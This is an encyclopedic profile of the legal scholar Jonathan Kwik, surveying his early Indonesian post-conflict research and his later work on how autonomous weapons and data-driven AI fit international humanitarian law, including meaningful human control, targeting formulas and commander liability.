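# Jonathan Kwik: career and research on military AI and the law of war

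## Legal education, early work in Indonesia and the law behind the later research

Jonathan Kwik is a legal scholar at the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague. He studies how armed forces can use artificial intelligence (AI) within international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought. He is known mainly for his doctoral research on autonomous weapon systems (AWS) and the resulting book, *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024). AWS usually means weapons that select and attack targets without further human action.

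Kwik comes from Indonesia and earned both his law degrees at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. The Asser Institute's *Dr Jonathan Kwik*, an undated staff profile, lists a Bachelor of Laws in international law and a Master of Laws, cum laude, in international criminal law and criminology. Kwik told the Asser Institute (2024) in an interview that he chose international law "not really because I found it so interesting in the beginning" but because a lawyer can apply it everywhere.

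From 2016 to 2019, Kwik taught at Soegijapranata Catholic University in Semarang, Java. According to *Jonathan Kwik*, his author page at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), he taught international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, and public international law, the general law between states. He was teaching these subjects before he published on weapons, and his first publications were mostly about the aftermath of fighting.

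### Ambon, maritime boundaries and child soldiers

Violence between Christians and Muslims broke out in January 1999 in Ambon, the capital of the Indonesian province of Maluku. Kwik wrote about its consequences with Yustina Trihoni Nalesti Dewi, a colleague in the Semarang law faculty, and several others. Dewi, Kwik and Watloly (2017), in *The Strategic Role of Lembaga Adat Negeri*, report about 15,000 deaths and more than 425,000 displaced people by October 2002. Those figures come from an anonymous, unpublished paper written for lobbying at the United Nations, so they may be unreliable. The three trace the conflict to political as well as religious tensions. Christians who had long held most administrative posts feared the rise of Muslim migrants, Muslims resented the favour that Dutch colonial rulers had shown to Christians, and political and military leaders in Jakarta had their own reasons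 to keep the violence going.

The article is about how little the victims could claim afterwards. International norms, as the UN General Assembly restated them in 2005, give victims a right to reparation, which covers restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction (such as a public apology) and guarantees that the violations will not recur. Indonesian law offered only compensation, only to victims of gross human rights violations, and only from a perpetrator whom a criminal court had convicted. People whose neighbours had burned down their houses mostly did not qualify. In the Tanjung Priok case, about a massacre in Jakarta, judges ordered payment of 1.15 billion rupiah (about $110,000) to the families of 13 victims, but the order lapsed when a higher court overturned the convictions.

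A government reconstruction programme of about 1 trillion rupiah, launched in 2003, paid for buildings and infrastructure but gave victims nothing, either individually or as groups. One refugee board reached only 10,000 of some 64,000 affected households, which Dewi and colleagues attributed to corruption and missing data. Officials also struggled to tell displaced people from people who pretended to be displaced to get land and money.

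Their proposal responds to that last problem, since villagers know who used to live in their village. Each customary community in Ambon (*negeri*) can have a *lembaga adat negeri*, a body that applies the community's customary law. A 2014 national law gave these bodies an official mandate, and Dewi and colleagues want them to coordinate reparation so that programmes use reliable local data and meet victims' needs. Their best precedent is the city of Palu, in Central Sulawesi. Its government set out to gather and verify data on about 768 victims of the violence of 1965 and 1966, and victims then received financial support, health insurance and scholarships. Because Palu acted through its city government, the example supports moving reparation out of Jakarta more than it supports having customary bodies coordinate it.

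The argument for that is cultural. During the conflict the Indonesian word for peace, *damai*, was taboo, and anyone who used it risked being called a traitor. People did accept the local phrase *hidop baku bae*, which means almost the same thing. In the village of Wayame, ten Muslims and ten Christians invoked it while they checked rumours, banned hateful talk about either religion and set up a market open to both. This is decent evidence that local custom could do what official language could not. But the same customs had failed to prevent the conflict. Dewi and colleagues answer that migration had eroded them and that religious loyalties had replaced ethnic ones. This is plausible, but if migration weakened the custom, a body whose authority comes from custom may have trouble winning the trust of migrants and their children. They reply in part that customary law gives newcomers formal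 recognition and a status of their own. Still, the evidence doesn't seem to justify their "little doubt" that the old values can reunite the city.

In *The Baku Bae Movement*, Dewi and Kwik (2019) studied an informal peace movement in Ambon that began small and grew into a community effort. They credited its success to broad grassroots participation and its appeal to moral values that both sides shared. They concluded that other regions would find the movement hard to copy, although its core values could help elsewhere. Kwik went on to co-write an article on cultural property and reconciliation in Ambon in 2020, and Dewi, Watloly and Kwik (2021) returned to the victims' claims in *Post-Conflict Reparation*.

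Kwik published two other articles in 2020. *Good Agreements Make Good Neighbours*, written with E. Pratomo and listed among the publications in the Asser Institute's *Dr Jonathan Kwik*, is about how states in South East Asia have settled disputes over maritime boundaries. *The Road to Ongwen* (Kwik, 2020), which is closer to Kwik's master's degree, is about how international criminal law portrays child soldiers.

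Dominic Ongwen was a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from northern Uganda. Its fighters kidnapped him on his way to school when he was ten, and he was reportedly fourth in command by the time he entered custody (Human Rights Watch, 2021). The International Criminal Court convicted him on 4 February 2021. The law treats a child soldier as the victim of the adults who recruit him, yet it holds a grown commander liable for what he does, which in Ongwen's case included conscripting children. The subtitle of Kwik's article describes these narratives as contradictory and presents the article as an attempt to consolidate them. The article appeared before the verdict, in the first issue of the *Asia-Pacific Journal of International Humanitarian Law*, published in November 2020 according to the University of the Philippines' *APJIHL 2020 Edition Online Launch*. Kwik now sits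 on the journal's board of experts. Of his early pieces, this one has the clearest link to his later work because it concerns individual criminal responsibility, which he went on to examine for commanders who use AWS.

His reasons for turning to AI sound much like his reasons for choosing international law. In the Asser Institute interview, he described the combination of law and autonomous weapons as new, likely to grow and "relatively future-proof", and said only a few lawyers also understood the technical side. He set out to become one of them. He explained in the University of Amsterdam's *Upgrade of the military handbook* (2024) that he studied only the technology during the first year of his doctorate there and took first-year computer engineering classes. He also complained that many of the lawyers who have to say how the law applies to AI have a poor understanding of what AI is.

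### The rules on attacks

Kwik's research applies rules that states adopted in 1977 in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, above all articles 51 and 57, and he mostly does not call for new law. Many of these rules are also customary law, so they bind states that never joined the Protocol, such as the United States.

For example, a commander might have a guided missile that could destroy an enemy lorry full of ammunition parked beside a town market.

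The first rule is **distinction**, which means the commander may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The market is not a military objective, but the lorry is, because it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the commander must treat that person as one. Article 51 also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Shelling the whole district in the hope of hitting the lorry would be unlawful even if a shell did hit it.

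**Proportionality** concerns the people in the market. The law allows attacks on lawful targets that may harm civilians, but forbids them if the expected harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". There is no fixed ratio. Destroying one lorry probably cannot justify killing forty shoppers, but it might justify damaging an empty stall. Because the rule refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, the test is what a reasonable commander could foresee from the information available at the time. An attack is therefore not unlawful merely because it turns out badly, and it may break the rule even if it harms nobody.

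Article 57 also requires **precautions in attack**. The commander must do everything feasible to verify that the lorry is a military objective, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. Here, that could mean using a smaller warhead or waiting until the market closes. If the attack may affect civilians, the commander must also give effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a commander with more time and equipment must do more.

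Finally, under the **duty to cancel or suspend**, those in control must call off an attack, if they still can, once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. For example, a school bus might pull up next to the lorry after the order to fire, or a new image might show that the lorry is carrying flour.

Kwik told the journalist Jip Koene (2024), in *UvA PhD student*, that the law is "very technology-neutral": the same rules cover guns, missiles, cyberattacks and AWS. He added that they leave plenty open to interpretation, such as how far in advance a warning has to come. AI makes some of these open points harder. If the missile is replaced with a drone that circles the town for half an hour and attacks any ammunition lorry it detects, the commander has approved strikes on vehicles that no person has looked at. Verification then depends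 largely on software, the estimate of civilian harm depends on how often that software mistakes a bread van for an ammunition lorry, and the duty to cancel has little effect unless a person or a system notices the bus. In the Asser Institute interview, Kwik imagined a drone that works well for twenty-five minutes and attacks a hospital in the last five. His thesis, *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* (2024), examines these rules from the position of the commander deciding whether to launch.

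### Data-driven AI and its errors

The software in Kwik's examples is data-driven AI. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, such as "if the object is hotter than this and longer than that, label it a tank". In data-driven AI, developers instead collect many examples, often with the right answer attached (this picture shows a tank, that one a bus), and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs match the answers. The result is a statistical pattern that usually works on material similar to the examples.

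But the pattern may have little to do with what the developers had in mind. In the University of Amsterdam interview, Kwik gave the hypothetical example of a system that is supposed to tell soldiers from civilians by signs like a rifle and a uniform, but that labels a civilian as a soldier because of a particular combination of headgear and belt. No one chose that combination as a criterion or would think to test for it. Reading the model's internal numbers rarely helps, because they do not correspond to reasons that a person could check.

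Testing helps, but less than an accuracy figure suggests. If 5 percent of a model's test images show snow, the model could mislabel every one of them and still score 95 percent. A commander who deployed it in snow would then have a useless weapon, despite the good test result. Kwik's list of questions for commanders includes whether anyone has tested the system in snow.

The civilian harm caused by a given error rate also depends on the surroundings. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass under the drone and ten carry ammunition. A model that is right 99 percent of the time about both kinds of vehicle will pick out about ten real targets and about ten civilian vehicles, so half of its strikes would hit civilians. On a road that only the enemy army uses, the same model would harm almost no civilians. A commander cannot learn from a laboratory test which of these outcomes to expect, yet proportionality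 depends on the civilian harm expected from an attack.

Some targets are easier for a system to identify than others. Kwik told Koene that a tank differs from a bus or a car in shape, weight and heat, and that a more specific choice of target leaves less room for mistakes. But an enemy can also deceive the system. In the University of Amsterdam interview, Kwik gave the example of hanging a cloth with a certain pattern on an apartment building so that the system classifies the building as military.

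## Doctoral research in Amsterdam: papers with Tom van Engers and others, up to 2023

Kwik did his doctorate at the University of Amsterdam's Faculty of Law. The university's notice of the defence, *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies*, lists Tom van Engers and Terry Gill as his supervisors and Harmen van der Wilt as co-supervisor. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 conference materials* (2023) list van Engers as professor of legal knowledge management, which involves putting legal rules into a form that computers can use. Gill specialises in the law of military operations and van der Wilt in international criminal law.

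The mix suited the subject, because whether a commander may launch an AWS depends on what the software is likely to do and on what IHL requires of a commander who knows this. If the attack goes wrong, what a criminal court could prove about the commander's state of mind also matters. Kwik had spent his first year on the technical side. Van Engers shaped the early papers most visibly, co-writing five of the nine publications that the Asser Institute lists for Kwik from 2021 to 2023. Kwik told the Asser Institute that the first article was the hardest to publish, because journals looked him up and found nothing. He advises young lawyers in the field to write with people from other disciplines.

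### Opaque AI and the duty to foresee

In *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021), Kwik and Van Engers asked whether armed forces may lawfully use weapons whose AI nobody can interpret. They defined opacity as the degree to which people cannot understand how a model reaches its outputs.

They start with the reasons armed forces want such AI. One is that the side that decides faster has an advantage, so when one side automates a step, its enemy has to follow. In missile defence, people are already too slow. Another is that such AI can work without radio links, which fail underwater and underground and which an enemy can jam. Some supporters also expect automation to reduce harm to civilians.

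These incentives push AI towards the hardest tasks. A weapon that has to work without a radio link may well be operating over an enemy-held city, among civilians and people trying to fool it. Programmers cannot write rules for every situation there, or for judgements that soldiers make by intuition, such as whether a civilian who approaches aggressively is a threat. Developers therefore turn to machine learning, which handles such situations better but is opaque. The alternative is to use the system only in simple environments. Israel's Guardium, an unmanned ground vehicle, operated autonomously only along the Gaza border, which is well mapped and changes little.

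No rule of IHL mentions opacity, but Kwik and Van Engers argue that several rules depend on someone being able to foresee what a weapon will do or explain afterwards what it did. They follow this argument through three stages.

Before a state adopts a weapon, it must establish that the weapon is not inherently indiscriminate. Testers cannot list every situation an opaque model will encounter, or check whether it relies on a coincidence like the headgear and belt in Kwik's example.

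When a commander deploys the weapon, proportionality and precautions both depend on expected harm. Commanders know roughly how wind affects a shell, but they are much less likely to know how a few more bystanders will change a neural network's output. Kwik and Van Engers want developers to find a model's weaknesses before deployment and pass them on, for instance as a list of conditions in which nobody may use the weapon. They do not expect anyone to analyse the model in the field. They cite the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as an example of what can go wrong. Its developers had paid too little attention to finding weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them.

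After an attack, the state must find the cause of any violation, prevent a repetition and prosecute serious breaches. The paper uses a case from finance to show how opaque algorithms could make prosecution harder. An American court convicted a trader, Michael Coscia, of manipulating a market with an algorithm, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for the manipulative function. If a learning algorithm had discovered the same strategy while maximising profit, prosecutors would have had little evidence of intent. In war, opacity could likewise protect users and designers by keeping them ignorant.

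Kwik and Van Engers write in the introduction that fully opaque AI is inconsistent with states' obligations, but by the end they say only that "an argument could be made" that states cannot use it and fully comply. The weaker claim seems right to the extent that the argument rests on the first two stages. IHL has never required perfect accuracy, and they accept that commanders could probably manage if they understood how inputs relate to outputs. Thorough testing in realistic conditions might give commanders that understanding even when nobody can interpret the model's internal workings. The argument is stronger after an attack, because no amount of earlier testing can explain a particular failure.

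But few real systems are completely opaque, so states have to decide how much performance to give up for more interpretability. The 2021 paper leaves this question open and says the better-performing system might save more lives. Kwik and van Engers focused on this trade-off in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), a book chapter listed in the University of Amsterdam's *H.C.J. (Jonathan) Kwik LLM*.

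### A framework for meaningful human control

Kwik's next paper was about meaningful human control (MHC), the idea that people must keep real influence over a weapon's use of force. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British campaign group Article 36 with putting the idea at the centre of the debate on AWS. The group left the word "meaningful" undefined to give states something to negotiate about. Almost everyone then endorsed the phrase, but they gave it different meanings. Critics warned that it could become a pleasant catchphrase with no common meaning, which would be no use to a commander deciding whether to launch.

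Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tried to derive a usable procedure from the disagreement. He collected conditions that states, international organisations, campaign groups and individual authors had described between 2013 and 2021 as necessary for human control or as contributing to it. He sorted these into six categories from Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2020 Swedish defence research report, then merged and split the categories until he had five: awareness, weapon selection (he calls it "weaponeering"), context control, predictability and accountability. He also searched for phrases such as "is a function of" and "can be achieved by", which show that one condition leads to another.

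Kwik does not say how many statements he collected, and he gave them all equal weight, so one academic's opinion counts as much as a government's. He was also looking for common ground, so it is less surprising that he found it.

The resulting sequence follows the deployer, Kwik's word for the commander who decides to use an AWS in a given attack. The drone that hunts for ammunition lorries around a town can illustrate the sequence.

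1. **Awareness.** The deployer learns what the drone can and cannot recognise, who is using the roads today, and how the drone will react to those surroundings and to enemy tricks.
2. **Weapon selection.** With that knowledge, the deployer decides whether to use the drone at all. Kwik regards this as the most powerful form of control over any weapon.
3. **Context control.** If the answer is yes, the deployer sets limits that make up for the drone's weaknesses: only lorries of a certain type, only the road to the depot, only for ten minutes. An operator may also watch over a live link and step in.
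4. **Prediction.** The deployer can now estimate what will happen. Predictability is something the earlier steps produce, and nobody can add it separately.
5. **Accountability.** If the drone attacks a bus, investigators can ask what the deployer knew and which limits the deployer set.

Afterwards the deployer assesses the results and uses them in the next decision. The steps can compensate for one another, so a deployer who understands a model poorly can restrict it more tightly, for example to an area without civilians. The sequence also explains why a person with a stop button may have no real control. Someone who doesn't know how the system fails, or trusts it too much, will not know when to press it.

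Kwik thinks the framework also helps with the responsibility gap, in which an AWS causes unlawful harm but no person meets the conditions for criminal liability. Blame normally requires both a guilty state of mind and a causal act. Programmers may have the knowledge but are far removed from the attack, while commanders are close to it but can claim they foresaw nothing. Kwik treats awareness and prediction as the knowledge, and choosing the weapon and its limits as the act. This works well for holding a reckless deployer liable, but less well when a careful one launches a well-tested weapon that still hits a bus. It also doesn't settle whether knowing about a small error rate amounts to criminal intent. Kwik wrote about the gap in a separate 2023 article.

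The framework perhaps half answers the charge of vagueness. It gives a commander an ordered list of questions, which the slogan never did, but it contains no thresholds. Kwik leaves open how much transparency states must design into a weapon and how much intelligence a commander must gather, and a real decision would depend on both. He also leaves open whether a live link is always necessary, citing four sources against this requirement and three for it, with one author on both lists. One scholar he cites suggests that some of the disagreement about MHC comes from opposed values. If so, sorting everyone's criteria into a sequence won't remove that disagreement.

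The journal published the peer reviews of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, and they are mixed. One reviewer called the paper excellent but noted that Kwik was very reluctant to take sides on the real controversies, and thought he might underestimate the black-box problem. That would be an odd weakness, since he had just published a paper on that problem. The other reviewer found nothing new except the synthesis, which is roughly true, though Kwik had set out to produce a synthesis.

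Researchers have not agreed on his version of meaningful human control or any other. *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (2024), a chapter in a handbook on warfare and AI, still describes the concept as hard to put into practice. Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) finds many versions that seem to diverge.

The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs twice invited Kwik to Geneva, where a group of government experts discusses AWS, to lecture diplomats on how the technology works. He told the Asser Institute that this was probably his proudest moment as a researcher. Another 2022 article, *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups*, turned from state armed forces to armed groups that might misuse such weapons.

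### Can a machine apply the rules itself?

In the MHC framework, a person does the legal reasoning. Kwik, van Engers and the computer scientist Tomasz Zurek also explored the case in which the machine does it. Zurek had funding from DILEMA, a project led from the Asser Institute on designing law and ethics into military AI. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022), the three responded to sceptics who hold that AI can never apply distinction or proportionality because both require subjective judgements that only people can make.

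The three researchers began with the targeting cycle, the routine NATO commanders follow when they plan an attack. Commanders analyse the goals, study possible targets, compare weapons, assign one, carry out the attack and assess the result. Legal tests already have fixed places in this routine, and the researchers rebuilt those tests as software with two parts.

The first part, which they call "cognitive", can be data-driven. It lists the possible attacks, each a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery. It then predicts the results of each attack and their probabilities, and scores those results for military advantage and effect on civilians. The second part, "reasoning", is rule-based. It applies the legal tests to these scores as explicit formulas, so that an investigator can later see which tests an attack passed or failed.

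This division partly answers the problem from 2021, since it keeps the opacity out of the legal tests. The researchers defend the remaining opacity by pointing out that human commanders can't say exactly how much weight they gave each injured waiter either. The law requires only that their judgement be reasonable.

Distinction works as a filter. If the direct target of an attack is a civilian or a protected object, the system drops that option, however great the advantage. Proportionality is a ratio. With $IH$ for expected incidental harm to civilians and $MA$ for expected military advantage, an attack is lawful only if

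$$\frac{IH}{MA} \le p$$

where $p$ is the point at which harm becomes excessive. Another test minimises harm by choosing the option with the lowest ratio. Further filters remove weapons banned by treaty, targets for which a less harmful alternative offers a similar advantage, and attacks that would achieve less than the commander wants.

In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) mention an enemy high command meeting in a hotel with civilians inside. Suppose the system finds three options, $p$ is 0.5 and the commander wants an advantage of at least 50. These numbers are all invented.

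| Option | Expected advantage | Expected harm | Harm divided by advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the officers' family homes | not scored | not scored | removed by the distinction filter |
| Drop a heavy bomb on the hotel | 90 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Fire a small missile at the meeting room | 80 | 16 | 0.20 |

The missile's harm score is an average of its possible results, weighted by probability. It has a 70 percent chance of causing harm scored at 10 and a 30 percent chance of causing harm scored at 30, so its score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16. The heavy bomb fails the proportionality test. The missile passes every test, so the system selects it.

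A fourth option is to wait and attack the officers' convoy on an empty road. They may take another route, so the expected advantage is only 30, but the expected harm is 3 and the ratio is 0.10. Under the 2023 formulas, only the option with the best ratio passes the minimisation test, so the missile fails it. The convoy attack passes, but its expected advantage is below the commander's minimum of 50. No option passes every test, so the system holds fire, although nothing about the missile strike has changed. A human commander could probably fire the missile lawfully, because commanders need not take a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage, as Kwik and colleagues say themselves. Applying the commander's minimum first would solve this case.

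The 2023 proportionality formula has a worse error, because as printed it would allow an attack with no military value. It replaces harm with a score for civilian well-being and requires the advantage to be no greater than $p$ times that score. Both errors look easy to correct, but they show that a formula can differ from the rule it is supposed to express even when lawyers and computer scientists write it together.

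The researchers assumed that other software could list the available attacks and tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, and did not build a targeting system themselves. They expected such software to become feasible soon for easier tasks, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), a six-page conference paper they wrote with a fourth author, reports an "experimental verification". Zurek and colleagues cite it as covering some of the legal tests, so the experimental support is for part of the reasoning. A machine that could produce scores good enough to use in the formulas remained hypothetical.

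Zurek and colleagues accept that scoring outcomes is the hardest part. Every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but they would not all agree on whether destroying a museum with all its art is worse than destroying a hotel with people inside. Reasonable commanders could therefore reach different decisions about the same attack. The researchers suggest that engineers could write a scoring formula, or that a model could learn from people's scores for many imagined outcomes. A commander could also supply the scores, though the machine would then do little more than arithmetic.

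This is a large concession to the sceptics. Schieman, who also thinks that following the laws of war is harder for machines than it looks, names three obstacles: the rules are of different kinds, the meaning of their terms varies, and applying them can require reasoning about the situation as a whole. The model handles the first fairly well by giving each test its own module. The other two remain in the scoring, where someone has to decide what counts as harm in a particular place and time.

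The model refutes the claim that nobody can write these rules as a program, but it does little to weaken the claim about judgement. Some of that second claim depends on how capable AI is at the time, so it may soon be out of date. But better AI would not determine the value of $p$, because the law contains no such number and someone would have to choose it before the attack.

The same three researchers published another chapter on values, proportionality and uncertainty in 2024. *Risks to IHL Compliance* (Kwik, 2026), slides for a talk in Brussels that June, still lists "difficulties in translating IHL into concrete specifications" among the problems.

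## The 2024 dissertation and book on the lawful use of autonomous weapons

Kwik defended his dissertation on 14 February 2024 and received his doctorate cum laude, according to the Asser Institute. T.M.C. Asser Press published the book version that August. In both, Kwik puts the reader in the position of a field commander who has an autonomous weapon available and an operation about to start, and asks how someone with little time and no training in computer science can decide whether to use it.

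In *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies*, a September 2024 blog post about the book, Kwik wrote that experience alone does not prepare commanders to judge the risks of autonomous weapons. A reasonably experienced commander can tell when a rocket launcher would put civilians at too much risk, but no amount of experience would reveal that a reflection from a stained-glass window can make an otherwise dependable autonomous weapon fail. Kwik therefore wanted a method that tells commanders what to consider without slowing them down too much. He built it from routines that officers already know, above all the NATO targeting cycle, and kept his framework for meaningful human control as its basis.

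Most definitions of an AWS are based on autonomy, as Sari (2026) notes. Kwik instead defines it as a "weapon system utilizing (partial) data-driven AI models", quoted by Laugrand (2025) in *Jonathan Kwik, Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies*, a review of the book. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the usual definition includes landmines and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Kwik's definition excludes landmines because they do not use data-driven AI models, but it could include a missile whose target a soldier picks if a trained model helps to guide the missile.

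This makes sense for Kwik's purposes, because the errors that worry him come from training on data. But his conclusions don't automatically apply to everything that diplomats call an AWS.

### What a commander needs to know about the weapon

Kwik starts with four measures of performance, which Laugrand lists as accuracy, robustness, reliability and understandability. Roughly, they measure how often the system is right, how well it handles unfamiliar inputs, whether it performs consistently over time, and whether people can make sense of its outputs. A system can do well on one and badly on another. A model that scores 95 percent in tests but fails whenever it snows, for example, is accurate but not robust.

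He then discusses the causes of failure: poor training data, human error, faulty components, and use in conditions the system wasn't designed for. Enemies can also cause failures, a subject he returned to at the Asser Institute.

Testers can never try every input, which creates a difficulty for commanders. Kwik's answer is the intended operational environment (IOE), a description of the conditions for which developers designed and tested the system, which programmers, reviewers and commanders all use. His example in *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* is "medium-to-low-density towns and suburbs, against regular forces, daytime, no extreme weather". As long as commanders stay within those conditions, they can rely on the reviewers' earlier legal assessment.

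This division of labour is sensible, because a commander can check whether it is daytime and whether the enemy is a regular army, but cannot check a neural network. The state has to supply the IOE, accuracy figures and training, and the commander has to apply them to the place and the day. The arrangement has two weak points. First, Kwik says that his method does not depend on whether an AWS has gone through extensive review or was smuggled across a border, but a smuggled weapon may come with no IOE at all. The logical decision would then be not to use it, but a desperate armed force may not accept that. Second, a short description can't list everything that affects a model. The stained-glass window could be in a quiet suburb, in daylight and good weather, so staying within the IOE makes failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

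### How limits on use can make up for a weak system

Many writers on AWS say only that these weapons must be sufficiently reliable or predictable. Laugrand credits Kwik with identifying the variables that a legal assessment needs. Some concern the weapon, such as its opacity and how well it distinguishes military targets from civilians. Others concern the surroundings, such as the density of civilians and the weather, or the mission, such as how long the system may operate, over what area and against which kinds of target.

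Commanders can often change an autonomous weapon's mission even though they usually can't change the weapon itself. If the weapon cannot tell a tram from a tank, the commander can confine it to an area without trams. This context control can help more than a large improvement in the software.

The following example uses invented numbers and is not Kwik's. A classifier flags 95 percent of the tanks it scans and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilian vehicles. The commander can let it search a whole district or a smaller zone that contains the same ten tanks but far fewer civilian vehicles.

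| | Whole district | Smaller zone |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks present | 10 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 990 | 90 |
| Tanks flagged, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged, on average | 49.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are tanks | about 16% | about 68% |

The commander gets this result by drawing a smaller box on a map. Engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to less than half a percent to get the same result across the whole district.

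Even so, almost a third of the flagged vehicles in the smaller zone are civilian, which may well be far too many. The improvement also depends on all ten tanks being in the zone. If only five are there, tanks make up only about 51 percent of the flagged vehicles. The calculation also assumes that the classifier is equally likely to mistake any civilian vehicle for a tank. If it only mistakes trams for tanks, choosing a zone without trams would prevent all of these errors, but choosing one without cars wouldn't help. A single accuracy figure shows only how often a system makes mistakes, so a commander also needs to know which mistakes it makes.

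### Applying the targeting rules

Kwik applies these variables to five rules: the ban on indiscriminate attacks, proportionality, the duty to minimise civilian harm, the duty to warn, and the duty to cancel or suspend. His strictest claim concerns indiscriminate attacks. According to Laugrand, Kwik holds that using an AWS outside the scenarios it was designed for should count as a violation in itself.

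Kwik's own account in *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* suggests a weaker rule. A commander who leaves the IOE loses the assurance that the reviewers' assessment gave, which is a reason to presume that the attack is indiscriminate but falls short of proof. Suppose a commander uses a daytime system at dusk against an armoured column in an empty desert. If leaving the IOE is a breach in itself, the attack is unlawful even with no civilian within fifty kilometres. If it only creates a presumption, the commander could rebut it with other evidence that the system can hit the column and nothing else. The presumption seems the better reading of the law, since article 51 is about whether an attacker can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. It also fits better with Kwik's view that limits on the mission can make up for weaknesses in the weapon.

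Laugrand adds that Kwik would treat use the same way if a human operator had not validated the targets beforehand. Taken literally, this would rule out most autonomous targeting, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of Kwik's work. In the blog post he uses "validated" to describe testing a system, so he may mean that people must approve the kinds of target beforehand.

Laugrand reports that Kwik regards context controls as obligations under the duty to take precautions. On this view, the commander in the tank example would break the law by searching the whole district if they could feasibly have used the smaller zone without giving up much military advantage.

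### What counts as one attack

All of these rules apply to an "attack", but it is unclear what counts as a single attack by an AWS. Kwik took up the problem in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), a paper for CyCon, a conference on cyber conflict. Lawyers often say that a commander must make the legal decisions for each attack. If every shot is an attack, AWS are unlawful, because no commander can make those decisions for a weapon that fires by itself. But if an attack lasts from when the weapon is switched on until it is switched off, a single decision can cover hours of autonomous violence. People who disagree about whether AWS are lawful may really be disagreeing about what counts as one attack.

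The Asser Institute (2024) illustrated the paper with a commander who activates an autonomous weapon at noon against a tank platoon. The weapon fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander uses it against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. Counting by shots gives thirteen attacks, by targets eight, and by activations two, while Kwik's method gives five.

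He reaches this result by grouping engagements that are close together in time and space. The institute did not explain how this produces five attacks, but most likely the platoon's tanks were close enough to form one attack, while each tank on the city's routes was far enough from the others to count as a separate attack.

The grouping matters most for proportionality. Suppose one of the tanks in the city is next to a clinic. If destroying all four counts as one attack, the advantage of destroying the other three can help to justify the harm to patients. If each tank is the target of a separate attack, the commander has to justify that harm by the advantage of destroying that one tank. The grouping also determines how often the duties to verify and to cancel arise, because the commander has to consider them again for each attack.

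Kwik rejects both extremes because the law balances humanitarian and military interests, and each extreme sacrifices one of them. His argument is convincing but limited, because closeness in time and space depends on context and reasonable commanders could draw the line in different places. A commander who wants fewer legal checks has an incentive to draw it generously.

### Whether to use an AWS at all

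A lawful weapon may still be a poor choice. According to Laugrand, Kwik argues that many of the advantages people claim for AWS aren't unique to them. If reconnaissance has already found a stationary ammunition lorry, a soldier can aim an ordinary guided missile at it, without the risk that an AI model will mistake something else for a lorry. Kwik's risk-benefit chart sets the advantages that only AI offers against the difficulty of using the system lawfully. He modelled it on the charts that armed forces already use for operational risk and collateral damage.

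The book ends with three flowcharts. The second takes the commander and legal advisers through articles 51 and 57 before an attack with an autonomous weapon system. If the system fails a test, the chart leads to a box marked "REJECT USE". In *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies*, Kwik wrote that commanders planning their next attack have no time to study half a dozen accuracy metrics.

Laugrand criticises the book as so technical that readers need prior knowledge of both IHL and AI, which makes it a book for specialists. The flowcharts partly address this, since a commander could use them without reading the preceding chapters. But a flowchart can only show at which step to judge whether the expected harm is excessive, and someone still has to make that judgement. Armed forces would probably need legal advisers who have read the book to train their commanders.

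Laugrand also thinks that the technical material pushes the law into the background, and that Kwik sometimes skims over the rules of IHL or reduces them to a few references. This is a more serious complaint about a legal monograph, although Laugrand calls the chapter on the targeting rules a central part of the analysis. He mostly praises the same technical depth, especially Kwik's attention to the operational environment, which he says other scholars too often neglect. The tank example supports him on this, because the surroundings alone took the same classifier from 16 to 68 percent.

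### Criminal liability

In the book, Kwik returns to the responsibility gap. He treats the commander's decision to activate the system in particular circumstances as the criminal act, and what the weapon does afterwards as a consequence of that decision.

Proving a guilty state of mind is harder, but according to Laugrand, Kwik finds serious trouble only with mental states between knowledge and negligence. If a commander sends a drone to a market to kill the shoppers, or knows that it will kill them, the drone is a tool like any other. Negligence is also fairly simple, because the question is what a careful commander would have done. Someone who flew a daytime system at night without checking the IOE can be negligent without having thought about any danger.

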